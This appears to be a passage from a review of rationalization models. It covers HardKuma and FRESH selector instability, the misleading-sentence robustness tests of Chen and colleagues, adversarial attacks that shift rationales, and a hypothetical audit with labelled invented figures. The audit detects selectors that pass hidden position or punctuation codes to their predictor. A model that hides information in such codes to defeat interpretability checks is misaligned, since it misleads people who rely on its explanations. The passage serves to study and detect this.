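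Their experiments tested whether people could understand the selector from its behavior. They trained HardKuma and the 2016 model to sort sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a synonym that also fit the sentence according to BERT, such as "solid" for "strong" in "a strong performance". Five graduate students checked 100 of these edits and judged that the sentiment stayed the same in 91, and that the original rationale was still adequate in all 91.

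| | HardKuma | 2016 model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.3% | 43.3% |
| Share of words selected | 24.9% | 23.1% |
| Edits that changed the selection | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Share of those changes at the edited word | 29.6% | 78.3% |

These figures cover only edits that left the predicted label the same. In HardKuma, the more accurate model, over 70% of the changes affected an unedited word, often five or more words from the edit. The changes were spread over most sentences, so a few odd sentences can't explain them.

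Graduate students with machine learning experience then studied ten real examples and answered 20 questions each. For each question, they saw two pairs of rationales, each pair showing a rationale before and after an edit, and chose the pair they thought came from the model. Together they got 45 of 80 answers right, where guessing would give about 40.

The experiments support the claim that people could not predict the selector's behavior even for one-word edits. Unstable selection does not prove that a model uses a code, because a sentence may contain several equally good reasons and a selector can switch between them harmlessly. HardKuma also counts a word as selected if its mask value is above 0, so a tiny increase can register as a change. The models were small and not very accurate, and there were only 80 answers.

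None of this contradicts the narrower claim that Jain and colleagues make for FRESH, that the rationale shows exactly what the predictor received. Zheng and colleagues reply that researchers already accept an opaque predictor, so if the selector is also opaque, it is unclear what about the model is interpretable. Jain and colleagues concede that they do not clearly understand how their predictor uses the rationale.

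### Adding a misleading sentence

A model that relies on good evidence should leave irrelevant sentences out of its rationale. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on five tasks in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by adding a sentence that points to the wrong label without changing the right one. For example, they added "The tea looks horrible" to a favorable review of a beer's appearance.

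They compared full-text BERT with VIB and SPECTRA, two BERT-based models that select a rationale. VIB samples its masks during training, while SPECTRA computes them without random draws. They also trained versions of BERT and VIB on human rationales where these were available. The table gives accuracy before and after a sentence is added, averaged over additions at the start and end of the text. For SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from the passage, it gives F1.

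| Model | FEVER | MultiRC | SQuAD | Beer, appearance | Hotel, cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-text BERT | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 | 93.8 → 59.5 | 99.5 → 79.3 |
| VIB | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 94.0 → 59.3 |
| SPECTRA | 84.0 → 76.5 | 63.8 → 63.3 | 65.5 → 45.5 | 95.4 → 89.7 | 94.5 → 51.3 |
| Full-text BERT with human rationales | 91.9 → 77.1 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 87.0 → 57.3 | – | – |
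| VIB with human rationales | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 | – | – |

Selection clearly helped on beer reviews, where both models lost about 6 points while full-text BERT lost 34. It made things worse on hotel reviews, which Chen and colleagues traced to the words the selector chose. When they added a sentence describing a car, VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time if it was "dirty" or "clean", but only half the time if it was "old" or "new". The selector had apparently learned to select words about cleanliness regardless of what they described.

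Chen and colleagues conclude that models with rationales are generally more robust on four of the five tasks, because their scores fell less. The scores after the addition are less favorable to these models. On SQuAD, full-text BERT lost more than VIB or SPECTRA but still scored higher than both. On MultiRC, every model ended up between 63% and 64%. SPECTRA lost only half a point there, but it started at 63.8%, when always giving the more common answer would score 54.8%. It made so little use of the passage that its score had little room to fall.

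Training on human rationales improved VIB's scores on clean text, but the misleading sentence wiped out the improvement. VIB therefore lost 3 to 9 points more when it had trained on them. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to the human rationales, but its final scores with and without them differ by at most 1.2 points. On MultiRC, the version trained on human rationales agreed better with them (36.1 against 15.8), but it also selected the misleading sentence more often (58.7% of the time against 35.8%).

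The FEVER results, broken down by which sentences VIB selected, connect the rationale to the prediction more directly. With the misleading sentence at the start, VIB was right 91.1% of the time when it selected the human evidence but not the misleading sentence, and 73.6% of the time when it selected the misleading sentence but not the evidence. When it selected neither, it was still right 77.7% of the time. Its predictor therefore had other clues, so a correct label doesn't show that it used the evidence.

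The sentence's position also mattered. On SQuAD, VIB's F1 fell from 77.1 to 40.9 with the sentence at the start of the passage, but only to 72.1 with it at the end. As a simple remedy, Chen and colleagues inserted random Wikipedia sentences during training and taught the selector to leave them out. On FEVER, this reduced the drop in VIB's score from 5.2 points to 0.6.

A model's rationale can also deteriorate without changing its prediction. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) searched for additions to the input that change the rationale but not the prediction. In all five models they tested, the rationale shifted toward meaningless words while the prediction generally stayed the same. Neither training on human rationales nor training that made the predictions more robust prevented this.

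### Moving to other kinds of text

If a model has learned real reasons for a label, it should also work on texts from a different source. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained HardKuma and FRESH on six sets of reviews and tested each trained model on two other sets. HardKuma's F1 did not differ significantly from that of a similar full-text network in 9 of the 12 combinations. For FRESH with its best scoring methods, this was true in 5 of 12.

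Two models can also be similar because both perform poorly. After training on IMDB film reviews, HardKuma had an F1 of 47.2 on Yelp business reviews and the full-text network had 41.0, even though the task has only two classes. The length of a rationale also depends partly on the training data. On short film-review sentences, HardKuma selected 57% of the text if it had trained on such sentences but only 14% if it had trained on Yelp.

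Chrysostomou and Aletras also measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness for full-text BERT, and found that both were often better on unfamiliar text. In one case, they trained a model on Yelp and scored words with DeepLift, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity on an empty input. Comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on short film-review sentences and 0.23 on IMDB. Randomly chosen words scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19, so DeepLift's advantage was 0.04 on all three datasets. On the unfamiliar text, the model was more sensitive to losing any words at all. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend always reporting a random baseline.

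### An audit of one classifier

Combining several tests can rule out explanations that each test leaves open. For example, a classifier might label film reviews positive or negative using 10% of the words and be right 90% of the time. An auditor first keeps the same words selected and edits the rest. If the label changes, information from outside the rationale is reaching the predictor, and the design has failed.

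The auditor then runs four checks:

1. **Mask-only probe.** Train a network to predict the classifier's decisions from its masks, and another to predict them from the length of the review alone.
2. **Complement accuracy.** Train a new classifier on the unselected words, closing the gaps so that the blanks reveal nothing.
3. **Edits to unselected words.** Change details that should not affect the verdict, such as the country where the film is set, and run the whole model again.
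4. **Edits to selected words.** Keep the mask fixed and replace the selected words, first with equivalents and then with opposites.

The invented figures below show what the auditor might find for four versions of the classifier.

| Check | Real evidence | Position code | Punctuation code | Dominant selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-only probe (54% from length alone) | 57% | 96% | 57% | 58% |
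| Complement accuracy (92% from the full text) | 66% | 91% | 91% | 87% |
| Labels changed by a new country | 1% | 1% | 1% | 14% |
| Labels changed by equivalents | 2% | 1% | 95% | 2% |
| Labels changed by opposites | 85% | 1% | – | 85% |

With the position code, the label can be predicted from the masks alone, and editing the selected words does not change the prediction. The probe does not detect the punctuation code, but replacing a comma with a full stop flips the predicted label while hardly changing the meaning.

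The dominant selector is the hardest to detect because its predictor responds correctly to the meaning of the selected words. The complement accuracy of 87% is suspicious but not conclusive, since a short rationale can't hold all the evidence in a long review. The country edits do provide conclusive evidence. With "Iran" in the review, the model might select "disappointed" and output "negative". With "Hawaii", it might select "interesting" and output "positive". Both words appear in both versions of the review, so neither rationale shows what changed the decision.

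If complement accuracy is low but edits to the selected words have no effect, the selector has probably passed on the evidence together with a code, and the predictor is using only the code. If the probe scores 75% but the predictor responds correctly to equivalents and opposites, the positions may differ for a reason other than a code, such as reviewers leaving their complaints until the end. The auditor can check this by moving the selected sentences to another part of the review, moving the mask with them and running the predictor again. If the predictor uses only the words, the label should stay the same.

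The third check covers only the details the auditor thinks to change. If the selector judges films by their director but the auditor edits only countries, the dominant selector's 14% would fall to about 1%, and complement accuracy would be the only remaining warning.
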